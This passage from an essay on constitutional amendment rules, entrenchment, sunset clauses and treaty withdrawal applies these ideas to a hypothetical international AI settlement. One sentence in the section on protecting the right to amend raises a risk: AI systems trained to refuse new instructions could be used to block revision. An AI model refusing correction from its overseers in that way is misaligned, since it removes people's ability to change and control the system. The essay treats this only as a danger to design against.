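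In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies loosened the rule for amending the constitution, then used the looser rule. The constitution had required one legislature to approve an amendment by simple majority and the next to ratify it by two thirds. In June 2023 the legislature cut its size from 84 seats to 60 by ordinary law. In February 2024 Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats, and its allies won three more. On 29 April, two days before the new legislature took office, the outgoing one approved an amendment that would let a single legislature both approve and ratify changes by a three-quarters vote. The new legislature ratified it on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to 3.

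On 31 July 2025 the same legislature both approved and ratified a second set of amendments, again by 57 to 3. The amendments removed the limit on presidential re-election, lengthened the term from five years to six, abolished the run-off and brought the next presidential election forward to 2027. A few years earlier, Albert had listed the country's presidential term limits among the world's unamendable provisions.

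Amendment became much easier even though the required share of votes rose from two thirds to three quarters. The old rule had protected the constitution mainly by making amendments wait for a second legislature, but it didn't stop the first legislature from approving the change after voters had already elected the second, so voters had no chance to react. Norway closes this gap by requiring politicians to propose an amendment before the election. Bukele was popular enough that his party might have won such an election anyway. The party and its allies also held 95 per cent of the seats, enough to meet almost any threshold short of unanimity, so only a check outside the legislature could have stopped them.

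Other countries protect the amendment rule explicitly. South Africa requires two thirds of the lower house for most constitutional amendments, but three quarters to change the clause on the country's founding values or the three-quarters rule itself. Canada can make most major amendments with the consent of its federal parliament and seven of the ten provinces, as long as those seven have at least half the population, but changing this formula requires the consent of parliament and all ten provinces.

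### Choosing a threshold for a few unequal parties

When a settlement has a few parties of unequal strength, a small change in the amendment threshold can give one of them a veto. The following checks assume that the parties will accept votes they lose, though the strongest may not.

1. List the coalitions that can pass or block a change, and ignore the percentage until that is done. Suppose five parties have 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the votes. At two thirds, only the largest has a veto. At three quarters, the second-largest gets one too, and the three small parties can block a change if they act together.
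2. Decide who must never be able to amend the agreement without outside help. For a ban on sole control of AGI, that means the leader and every party it could plausibly buy or threaten.
3. Count both parties and weight, as Canada does. A rule that counts only states lets the smallest block everything, while a rule that counts only money or computing power lets the two largest run the agreement.
4. Set the threshold clause by clause, according to which error would be worse. Four of six companies might be enough to update a technical definition, while all six should have to agree before one of them takes over the others' auditor.
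5. Make the amendment rule at least as hard to change as the hardest clause it protects. Give the same protection to the rules on membership and voting weights. In a group of nine with a two-thirds rule, a leader with two allies can't block an amendment. If it gets one more ally admitted, it can.
6. If the agreement requires a second vote, make sure that something outside the proposers' control has to happen after the first one. An election in one member country is a weak check if the government there controls the press. Elections in three countries would be a stronger one.
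7. Where a change would shift power among the parties, delay its effect until they can no longer be confident of who will gain. If the leader's advantage is likely to last longer than any tolerable delay, require the consent of the parties that stand to lose.
8. Recalculate the threshold whenever a member joins or leaves, or when two members merge. If two of six companies become one, a two-thirds rule still requires four votes, but now out of five, and any two companies can block a change where it used to take three.

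## What, if anything, to put beyond amendment

Unanimity is the strictest amendment rule that still allows change. A dominant party might satisfy even this rule by bribing or frightening the last holdout, so some constitution-makers forbid certain amendments altogether. Lawyers call such provisions unamendable clauses or eternity clauses.

*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that 17 per cent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had clauses that put some rules or principles beyond amendment. The share rose to 27 per cent for those adopted from 1945 to 1988, and to 53 per cent for those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

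*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau 2018) gives many examples of what unamendable clauses protect. France and Italy protect the republican form of government, East Timor the separation of powers, and Romania and Ukraine citizens' rights. The Central African Republic protected its presidential term limit until 2023, when the president's supporters replaced the whole constitution. Other clauses have little to do with basic principles and record a compromise between the groups that wrote the text.

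### Germany's clause and India's doctrine

West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949, after the Weimar Republic had given way to dictatorship, and the drafters included Article 79(3) to stop anyone from dismantling democracy by amendment. It forbids changes that affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament can amend nearly everything else with two thirds of the votes in both chambers. Although the drafters never faced the question, judges have since used the clause to decide how much power Germany may hand over to the European Union.

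India's constitution contains no such clause, so judges created a limit themselves. For decades a single party, Congress, could usually win the two-thirds vote that most amendments needed. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not restrict fundamental rights, even by amendment. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the court voted seven to six to replace this rule with the basic structure doctrine, which lets Parliament amend even the provisions on rights as long as its amendments leave the constitution's basic structure intact.

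The judges didn't agree on a list of the basic structure's contents. Justice Khanna borrowed an image from the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had written that an amending body cannot change "the fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Conrad later remarked that the image almost had the force of an argument by itself. That is a good reason to be wary of it, because judges still have to decide which parts of a constitution are pillars.

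Indian judges have often used the basic structure doctrine to protect the courts. In 1975 they rejected an attempt to stop them from reviewing the prime minister's election, and in 1980 an attempt to exempt all amendments from review. Both rulings also protected democracy. It is harder to argue that their 2015 decision did. It struck down an amendment giving the government a larger say in choosing judges, and preserved a system found in few other democracies, in which senior judges choose new ones.

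Dixon and Landau prefer written limits on amendment, partly because most judges will not create such limits themselves. In 2011 Hungary's constitutional court declined to strike down an amendment that reduced its powers, and one reason it gave was that the constitution had no eternity clause.

### Amendment as a delegated power

An amendment normally overrides any older text it contradicts, so an "unconstitutional amendment" sounds illogical. Roznai's doctoral thesis, *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014), starts from this puzzle. His solution uses a distinction that Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès drew during the French Revolution between a people's power to make a constitution and the lesser powers that the constitution creates, such as those of parliaments and courts.

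Roznai places the amending power between the two. Like the people, an amending body can write constitutional rules, but it exists only because the constitution created it, so he compares it to a trustee, who manages property on someone else's behalf and on that person's terms. The amending body must obey any limits in the text, including unamendable clauses.

An amending body must also respect some unwritten limits. A trustee may not use the trust to destroy it, so an amending body may not abolish the constitution or the principles that define it. It must also act in good faith, for example by not passing an ordinary law as an amendment just to keep it away from the courts. The thesis also places amending powers on a spectrum, with fewer limits the closer the procedure comes to a decision by the whole people.

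The theory works best where a people set the terms of its own constitution. But foreign occupiers shaped the constitutions of post-war Japan and Germany, and dictators have written others. Hungary left communism in 1989 by amending its 1949 constitution, and Chile moved to democracy by amending Pinochet's. A Hungarian court applying the theory in 1989 would have had to defend the principles of a one-party state. Roznai thinks both countries suffered for not making a clean break with the old text, but amendment also let them change regimes peacefully.

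A more common objection is that unamendable clauses give judges the final say on what they mean. If judges misread an ordinary provision, voters can correct them by amending it, but they can't do that with an unamendable one. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns drafters that even a consensus in parliament with strong public support might not be enough to change such a provision. Waldron's complaint about judges who overrule legislatures is stronger here, because the legislature can't respond with an amendment.

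Roznai replies that the people can still write a new constitution, and that judges who enforce the limits only ensure that fundamental changes are made that way. This reply depends on everyone being able to tell when the people have chosen a new constitution. In practice, a president calls an assembly and claims to act for the people, and opponents have to decide whether the president is founding a new constitutional order or staging a coup.

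An AI treaty would avoid part of this difficulty, because everyone would know who had set the terms. If nine governments created a board to run a joint AI project, the board could hardly claim the power to remove the limits they had placed on it. However, international law lets the parties to a treaty end or replace it at any time if they all agree, so an unamendable clause could stop the board or a majority of the governments, but not all nine together. In a treaty between two powers, such a clause would add nothing to the usual requirement that both consent to any change.

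### Wrongs that drafters put out of reach

The drafters of the American constitution used an unamendable clause to protect the slave trade. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V forbade amending that rule until then. South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803, and ships landed tens of thousands of Africans there before a federal ban took effect on 1 January 1808. *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2016) cites the protection of the trade as an example of a value that was already wrong when the drafters adopted it.

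The clause was a bargain between slave-holding states and the others, and its victims were not represented at the convention. Their absence is the main reason to distrust permanent promises made by whoever happens to be negotiating. The parties to an AI settlement could just as easily agree to protect something that suits them all but harms people in countries without an AI industry.

In March 1861, after seven states had left the Union, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Roznai argues that Americans could have repealed the Corwin Amendment even if it had been ratified, because an amending body cannot limit itself. Yet under his theory, the same words would have been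 binding if the drafters had put them in the original Constitution in 1787. The theory therefore gives the strongest protection to the first drafters' choices, whether or not those choices were right.

Portugal's constitution of 1976, written soon after a left-wing revolution, made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 parliament removed it from the list of unamendable principles, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. The original clause had protected the principle but not the list itself. Roznai thinks judges should treat such lists as unamendable too, even when the text doesn't say so. A drafter can close the gap by adding a sentence that protects the list, but Portugal was probably better off being able to change it.

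### Guardians who removed the limits

An unamendable clause also depends on the people who enforce it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term, made that limit unamendable and imposed a ten-year ban from office on anyone who tried to change it. Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, adds that promoting re-election could bring five to ten years in prison.

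In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras defied court orders by preparing a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. He never said he wanted another term, but his opponents were sure he did. On 28 June soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Congress, which had no power to remove a president, then declared that he had lost office by violating the term-limit clause.

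Six years later, many of the same people got rid of the limit. Congress had illegally replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber in 2012. On 22 April 2015 the chamber ruled in favour of a former president and fifteen legislators from the governing party, holding that the term-limit clauses violated freedom of speech and voters' free choice. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, called the legal analysis "strikingly weak". The judges had used the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments, which protects a constitution's original core from later changes, against that core. President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017.

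Nicaragua had set a precedent in 2009, when a supreme court controlled by President Daniel Ortega used the same doctrine to strike down term limits (Landau and Sheppard 2015, *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*). In Bolivia the limit was amendable, and in February 2016 President Evo Morales asked voters to relax it so that he could run again. They refused, but in November 2017 the constitutional court let him run anyway, ruling that the limit violated his political rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. He ran in 2019 and resigned amid protests over the count. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, advised that it contains no right to indefinite re-election.

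Colombia shows that judges can also block an amendment, even with less support from the constitution's text. Its constitution let the court review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2010 the court nevertheless blocked a referendum that would have allowed President Álvaro Uribe a third consecutive term, and Uribe accepted the ruling. The judges reasoned that a president in office for twelve years would control nearly all the institutions meant to check him, and they found that other presidential democracies rarely allowed more than two four-year terms.

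Ecuador's constitution was much better written, but the result was worse. It required a referendum for any change to its "fundamental structure" and had the constitutional court decide which procedure each proposal needed. In 2014 the court, which was under President Rafael Correa's influence, let him abolish term limits through a congress he controlled. Judicial independence seems to have mattered more than wording in both countries.

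ConstitutionNet's *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America* looked at five attempts to remove or loosen term limits and found that the defences had failed or were failing in four. The sample makes term limits look weaker than they are, because it leaves out presidents who left office when their terms ended. Dixon and Landau cite a 2011 paper by Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins that found term limits surprisingly effective in democracies.

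Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* argues that barring presidents from consecutive terms may work better than barring them from re-election permanently. A president who can never return has an overwhelming reason to find a way around the rule, while one who can run again after a term out of office has a reason to wait. The members of an AI project could copy this by rotating its leadership instead of excluding any member for good.

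### Protecting a few clauses more than the rest

Dixon and Landau propose tiered design, in which a constitution has several amendment rules. Most provisions stay fairly easy to change, and a few get much stronger protection. They think this works better than a single moderate threshold, which may make a tax formula too hard to correct and still be too low to stop a would-be autocrat.

They would reserve the top tier for what they call the democratic minimum core, which is whatever a country needs to keep its elections competitive, including free speech, the right to form parties, and independent courts and electoral authorities. Leaders in Venezuela and Hungary attacked institutions like these first, which is some evidence that such institutions belong in the top tier. South Africa comes close to this design. Changing its founding values, which include regular multi-party elections, takes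 a three-quarters vote and the support of six of the nine provinces.

Drafters can make the wrong things hardest to amend. In California, voters can pass an amendment by themselves, while a more fundamental "revision" first needs the approval of two thirds of the legislature. In 2009 the state's supreme court decided that a ban on same-sex marriage was only an amendment, because it did not alter the structure of government. Dixon and Landau think this is backwards, because a popular vote is most useful when politicians are protecting their own powers and most dangerous when it targets a minority.

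Drafters can also put too much beyond amendment. Ecuador required an elected constituent assembly for any amendment that restricted a right. When the court let Correa abolish term limits, it reasoned partly that this expanded people's right to choose their leaders. His successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted the limits back but faced a real risk that the court would call this a restriction of rights. A clause meant to protect citizens would then have protected the removal of a check on the president. Moreno scheduled a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in February 2018.

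Drafters can also combine precise rules with broad principles, as Dixon and Landau recommend. People can rally to defend a precise rule. In 2017 Paraguay's senate voted to use the ordinary amendment procedure to permit presidential re-election, although the constitution plainly required a harder one. Mass protests followed, and the lower house rejected the plan. But a determined government can work around a precise rule. Hungary's governing party defended each of its changes by pointing to a similar law in some other democracy, although together the changes made the party very hard to remove. Only a broad principle would cover their combined effect.

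### Sorting the candidates for an AI settlement

A ban on any one person, company or state controlling the most capable AI is the strongest candidate for the top tier of entrenchment. If the ban fails, the parties may lose the means to correct their other mistakes. It also persuades weaker governments to sign. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2022) notes that easy amendment can make political actors less willing to negotiate compromises.

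The ban would need both a broad principle and precise rules. The principle might say that nobody may direct the most capable systems without the other parties' consent. The rules could say that no member may hold the only copy of a model, or run one above a certain size without telling the others. A smaller majority should be able to update the rules, but an independent panel would have to confirm that the new ones still satisfied the principle, as South Africa's court did with the final constitution.

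Even this ban should probably not be absolute, because an absolute ban would leave the parties no lawful way to create a single authority if racing projects ever made one the safer choice. Honduras shows what can happen when a constitution leaves no accepted way to make a change that somebody badly wants. Nine governments could instead allow the change only if all nine vote for it, and all nine vote for it again two years later. A leader who could frighten the other eight into voting for it twice would not be stopped by an unamendable clause either.

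Some basic rights should be put beyond amendment along with the ban, because people can't tell whether anyone is breaking it unless they can speak freely, organise and find out what governments and companies are doing with AI. Most other rights belong on a lower tier, because reasonable people disagree about them and AI will make some of the disagreements worse. If the drafters gave permanent rights to every "person", later judges might exclude AI systems that turned out to have feelings. Or they might include them, and let a company that runs a million copies of a model claim a million sets of rights.

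The right to amend should itself be protected from amendment. Otherwise a majority could abolish it, and would be most tempted to do so just after getting the terms it wanted. Drafters can forbid this one change without settling any question of policy. They should also consider how a majority could block amendment indirectly, such as by no longer calling the meetings at which members propose amendments, or by handing the project's daily work to AI systems trained to refuse new instructions.

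Substantive moral aims, such as maximising human happiness or keeping humans in charge for ever, should stay out of the top tier. Drafters can entrench only what they already agree on, and their agreement is little evidence that it is right. A permanent ban on slavery in 1787 would have spared millions of people, but the delegates to the Constitutional Convention would never have written one. A preamble can state moral aims without preventing anyone from reconsidering them.

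### Whether to entrench only the means of revision

Drafters might go further and entrench only the means of revision. If they are unsure what people should want from AI, they can at least keep people able to find out and change course. A mistaken policy would then last only until enough people noticed the mistake. Michael Rose argues in Intergenerational Justice Review that nobody can leave later generations completely free, because full self-determination for them is a contradictory demand. He thinks today's decision-makers should consider later generations' interests and make sure that the constitution lets those generations govern themselves.

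But procedures embody values too. Apart from temporary protection for the slave-trade clause and a tax provision, the American drafters gave special protection to only one rule, which concerned voting in the Senate. No state can lose its equal share of seats there without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had roughly twelve times as many people as the smallest. By 2020 California had about 68 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators. Someone who thinks that people rather than states should count equally will regard this rule as an entrenched injustice, even though it prescribes no policy.

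An AI settlement would raise the same dispute. Votes could be allocated by population, money or computing power, or each government could have one. If AI systems ever deserve a vote, giving each system one vote will not work, because somebody could copy them overnight.

*Tiered Constitutional Design* proposes comparing many democracies and protecting only what nearly all of them have in common. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design* (2024) likewise argues that there is far less room for reasonable disagreement about the democratic minimum core than about the rest of a constitution. This is persuasive for a country with dozens of peers, but an AI settlement has none. China, whose participation any global agreement would need, also does not accept competitive elections as part of the core.

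The drafters could still protect less than a full procedure by guaranteeing only that the parties can reopen any decision and that no party loses its place in the process without consenting. The voting weights would then be easier to change. Americans could have adjusted the states' votes in the Senate under a guarantee like that. But they might not have formed the union on those terms, because Delaware had instructed its convention delegates not to give up the state's equal vote.

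## Expiry dates and scheduled reconsideration

People may be free to reopen an old decision and never do so. Changing a rule takes votes and effort, so a busy legislature can leave a bad one alone for decades. Drafters can force a decision with a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date or event unless somebody renews it. Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years, whereas modern legislatures put expiry dates only on selected laws. A review clause is milder because it obliges people to reconsider a rule at set times but leaves the rule in force if they do nothing.

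### Who has to win again

A permanent law stays in force until its opponents win a repeal, while a law with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a renewal. Where several bodies must agree to a repeal or a renewal, this difference can decide whether the law survives.

Suppose a law lets inspectors into data centres, and a lower house, a senate and a president must all agree to pass, renew or repeal it. Both houses want to keep the law and the president wants to end it. If the law is permanent, it stays, because neither house will vote for a repeal. If it expires this year, the president can end it by refusing to sign a renewal.

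| Bodies that want the law | If it is permanent | If it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Stays | Stays |
| Two | Stays | Lapses |
| One | Stays | Lapses |
| None | Ends | Lapses |

Even a popular law can lapse when it reaches its expiry date. If three bodies must all agree to renew the law, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting it at that point, the law has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving. If the law were permanent and all three had to agree to repeal it, its chance would be above 99 per cent.

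An expiry date also gives reluctant supporters more bargaining power. Suppose the president would accept weaker inspections but not the present ones. If the law is permanent, the two houses have no reason to compromise. If it is about to expire, they have to choose between weaker inspections and none.

Drafters can offset the shift by making renewal easy. Among nine states, a rule that lapses unless four vote to keep it needs the same support as a rule that stands until six vote to repeal it. The two rules differ only when states fail to vote, for instance because a crisis prevents the meeting. Drafters should therefore ask whether it would be worse in that situation to lose the rule or to be unable to repeal it.

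### How often legislatures simply renew

Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is the main account of laws with expiry dates, which make up a significant part of the US Congress's work. He argued that they change the balance of power between institutions. Congress can give the president a temporary power and take it back by doing nothing, while repealing a permanent one would need the president's signature or two thirds of each house. He thought lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks, because they will know more by the time they vote again. American states similarly use expiry dates to control their agencies, and the threat of letting an agency lapse gives the legislature influence over what it does, according to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*.

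Kysar (2011) disagreed in *Lasting legislation*, arguing that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. The American tax credit for research supports her view. Congress introduced it in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave companies a reason to lobby and politicians a reason to court them, even though the credit was hardly ever in real danger.

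Reviews of whole agencies have had somewhat more effect. Texas has reviewed most of its agencies about every 12 years since the late 1970s, and has abolished a few dozen but kept the large majority. A 2025 study of American states by Quandt and Jones, summarised in Quandt's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, found the most consistent economic gains where expiry dates applied to agencies. Expiry dates on individual regulations helped only where legislators seriously reviewed the regulations and were willing to let them lapse. States that review their agencies carefully may also be better governed in other ways, so the expiry dates may not account for all of the gains.

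Some laws do lapse, even with majority support. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension of the ban to a bill, but the bill then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act widened the government's surveillance powers, but 16 of its provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, with some added safeguards. It set a new deadline of 2009 for the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress gave the same deadline to a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist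 group.

Congress then renewed these three powers six more times, and three of those renewals lasted three months or less. From 2006 the government had secretly used the provision on business records to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The details were classified, so most members of Congress who voted for renewal in 2010 and 2011 probably knew little about this and lacked the information they needed to reconsider the powers at the scheduled votes.

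That changed in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents that revealed the programme. At the next deadline, in 2015, the Senate's leaders wanted to renew the powers unchanged but could not find the votes. The powers lapsed on 1 June. A day later Congress restored them in a law that ended the mass collection of phone records. Critics of the programme might never have won a vote to repeal the powers, but because the powers had expired, their supporters had to accept limits to get them back.

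In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of another renewal. President Trump threatened a veto, the two houses never agreed on one version, and the three powers lapsed, although the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun. Congress had made 14 of the original 16 temporary provisions permanent at their first real test, and the other two lasted more than 18 years. An AI treaty that relies on expiry dates should also guarantee that the people who vote on renewal can find out how officials have used the powers.

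### Canada's five-year override

Canada has written an expiry date into its constitution. Section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature protect a law from challenge under many Charter rights, including freedom of expression and equality. The protection lapses after five years at most unless the legislature renews it. The law then remains in force, but courts can strike it down. Israel went further in its 1994 basic law on freedom of occupation, under which a law that overrides the right expires after four years.

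Brosseau and Dodsworth recount in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (2024) that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let legislatures override fundamental freedoms only if the override expired after five years. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg expected the deadline to force regular reconsideration, often by a new government. Legislatures cannot override the right to vote, so citizens can still vote out the politicians who use the clause.

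The deadline has worked at least once. In 1988 Quebec used the override to keep a ban on outdoor commercial signs in languages other than French, after the Supreme Court ruled against such a ban. When the override ran out in 1993, the province lifted the ban and required only that French be the most prominent language. But in 2024 Quebec renewed a different override for another five years. It protects the province's 2019 secularism law, which bars many public employees from wearing religious symbols at work.

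In the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), decided on 27 November, six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used the override for its secularism law. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature need not wait for a court to rule against its law before using the override, or justify using it. That leaves the five-year limit and the next election as the main checks on an override. However, the court struck down the ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature because it violated democratic rights that no legislature can override.

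The judges left unclear whether courts can declare that a law violates the Charter while an override keeps it in force. CBA National counted a four-to-three majority for allowing such declarations. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this is a binding holding because, on his reading, only one of the four directly addressed the question. The court is due to hear a Saskatchewan case on the same issue in March 2027. A declaration would give voters and legislators an independent opinion before they decided whether to renew the override.

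Governments can also renew too soon. Global News' *Fréchette to renew Charter override clause for language law as legislature resumes* (2026) reported in May that Quebec's premier, Christine Fréchette, planned to renew the override for a 2022 language law a year early. Her opponents would then have to take a position before the election of 5 October. A five-year renewal from mid-2026 would run until 2031, so the legislature elected in October, whose term ends in 2030, would never have to vote on it. Drafters can prevent this by allowing renewal only in the final months before expiry, or only by a legislature elected since the last vote.

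### Asking voters about a new constitution

The constitutions of fourteen American states require a regular vote, usually every 10 or 20 years, on whether to call a constitutional convention. If voters say no, the existing constitution stays in force. The vote matters mainly because politicians who benefit from the current rules have no reason to call a convention themselves. It partly answers Jefferson's complaint that legislatures obstruct change, without the risk of accidental expiry that worried Madison.

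Voters nearly always reject a convention. The last state to hold one as a result of these votes was Rhode Island in 1986. About 70 per cent of Alaska's voters said no in 2022, and more than 60 per cent of Rhode Island's did in 2024. In Maryland in 2010, about 54 per cent of those who answered the question said yes, but the state required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and many had left the question blank.

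Michigan's voters decide every 16 years whether to call a constitutional convention, and they rejected one again in November 2026. House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, reported that business groups, unions and campaigners had spent nearly 3 million dollars opposing it. These groups warned that a convention could undo provisions voters had already approved, such as the 2022 amendment protecting access to abortion. Arney (2026), in *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*, reported that on the same day voters approved limits on political donations from utilities and government contractors. They were evidently willing to change particular rules but not to reopen the whole constitution.

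Members of an AI settlement would have similar fears about a general review, since each would have terms it did not want to lose. They might find it easier to review one part at a time, such as inspections one year and voting shares another. They should also ensure that each review can start without anyone's permission. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to call a convention, but the legislature has not held that vote since 1970.

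### What should expire, and what should trigger it

An expiry date helps whoever wants a rule to end, so it suits grants of power better than restraints on power. If nine governments let one member run their AI project for five years, that member must persuade the others to let it continue. If they ban sole control of AGI for five years, a member that hopes to take control only has to block the ban's renewal. It is less clear whether technical limits should expire. They go out of date quickly, but if a limit on training lapsed while the parties were arguing about its replacement, they might all start racing. A review clause that keeps the old limit in force until they agree on a new one would be safer, as long as the old limit still does some good.

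Nobody can dispute whether an expiry date has arrived, but the people who set the date may choose one that suits them. In 1798 the Federalist party, which controlled Congress and the presidency, made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of either. The law did not protect the vice-president, their opponent Jefferson, and it expired on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. The Federalists could therefore use it against their critics without fearing that it would be used against them if they lost the election.

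An expiry triggered by an event can follow a rule's purpose more closely than a fixed date can. Anthropic's founders used one when the company filed to go public in October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The seven founders control a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five must leave first. The event is easy to verify, and the 90 days presumably prevent a sudden death or resignation from ending their control immediately.

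However, the founders largely decide when the event will happen. If three of them stay for 30 years, they keep control for 30 years, however well or badly they use it. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but they can do so without losing the vote. Many investors prefer a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a company's listing unless shareholders extend them.

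Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. Its power has no end date but can be amended. If the trust is meant to restrain people with money at stake, leaving out an end date is the right choice, because nobody can escape the restraint just by waiting. The protection then depends on how strict the amendment rule is.

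The most relevant events for AI treaties would be changes in capability or safety, which are much harder to verify than the number of founders. Suppose a ban on a training method lapses once an independent panel finds the method safe. The party that wants to use the method will press the panel for an early finding, while its rivals may press for delay. The parties could set a date by which the panel must report, and keep the ban in force if the panel reports that it can't tell whether the method is safe.

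### Postponement by ordinary law

Lawmakers faced a similar choice over the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on companies according to how risky their AI systems are. The duties for many high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. But the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties once standards or other guidance were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates alone, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months.

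The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The EU had passed it by its ordinary procedure, which needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. The same law also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026. Because the EU could change its rules by ordinary law, it could respond to a new abuse within months, but it could also postpone its own requirements just before they began.

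A postponed deadline can be postponed again. The EU's law against importing goods linked to deforestation was to apply from December 2024, but lawmakers delayed it by a year in 2024 and by another year in 2025. Each delay can make the next more likely. In *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015), the legal scholar Jason Oh stresses that it matters whether well-informed people expect a temporary law to continue, as well as whether it does. Companies likewise prepare for a start date only if they expect it to hold. If most wait, lawmakers hear at the next deadline that industry isn't ready, and the companies that did prepare have paid for nothing.

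Drafters of an AI settlement could allow one postponement by an ordinary majority and require a larger majority for a second. They could also make simpler duties, such as reporting serious accidents, start on the original date even if the others are postponed.

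## Duration, review and withdrawal in treaties

Legislatures can postpone or repeal a law, and the change applies to everyone under that law. A state, however, can often leave a treaty on its own while the other parties remain in it. Treaty drafters therefore have to decide how long the commitments should last and what a state must do before it withdraws.

### When a treaty is silent

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets default rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, a party can leave only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

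In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party. North Korea is still a party, though the treaty has done little to protect people there.

Article 62 allows a party to end a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only under strict conditions, and the International Court of Justice has never upheld such a plea. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Hungary made this plea over a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. In May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, arguing among other things that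 communism had fallen and that people now knew more about the environmental risks. The Court rejected the plea in 1997. It held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already had clauses for taking them into account.

That ruling suggests that Article 62 may not be a reliable way out of an outdated AI treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the article might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the drafters would almost certainly have discussed that danger, so a court could find that they had foreseen it.

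If one party seriously breaches a treaty, Article 60 allows the others to end or suspend it by unanimous agreement. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might, any other party can also suspend the treaty for itself without the others' consent. Unlawful withdrawal counts as a serious breach.

### How long states promise for

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, made between 1925 and 2004. She reports in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the typical agreement has a fixed term. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements set an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

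Most agreements also let a party leave early. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of the sample. Escape clauses, which let a party suspend some of its duties without leaving, appeared in 19 per cent, and some agreements had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

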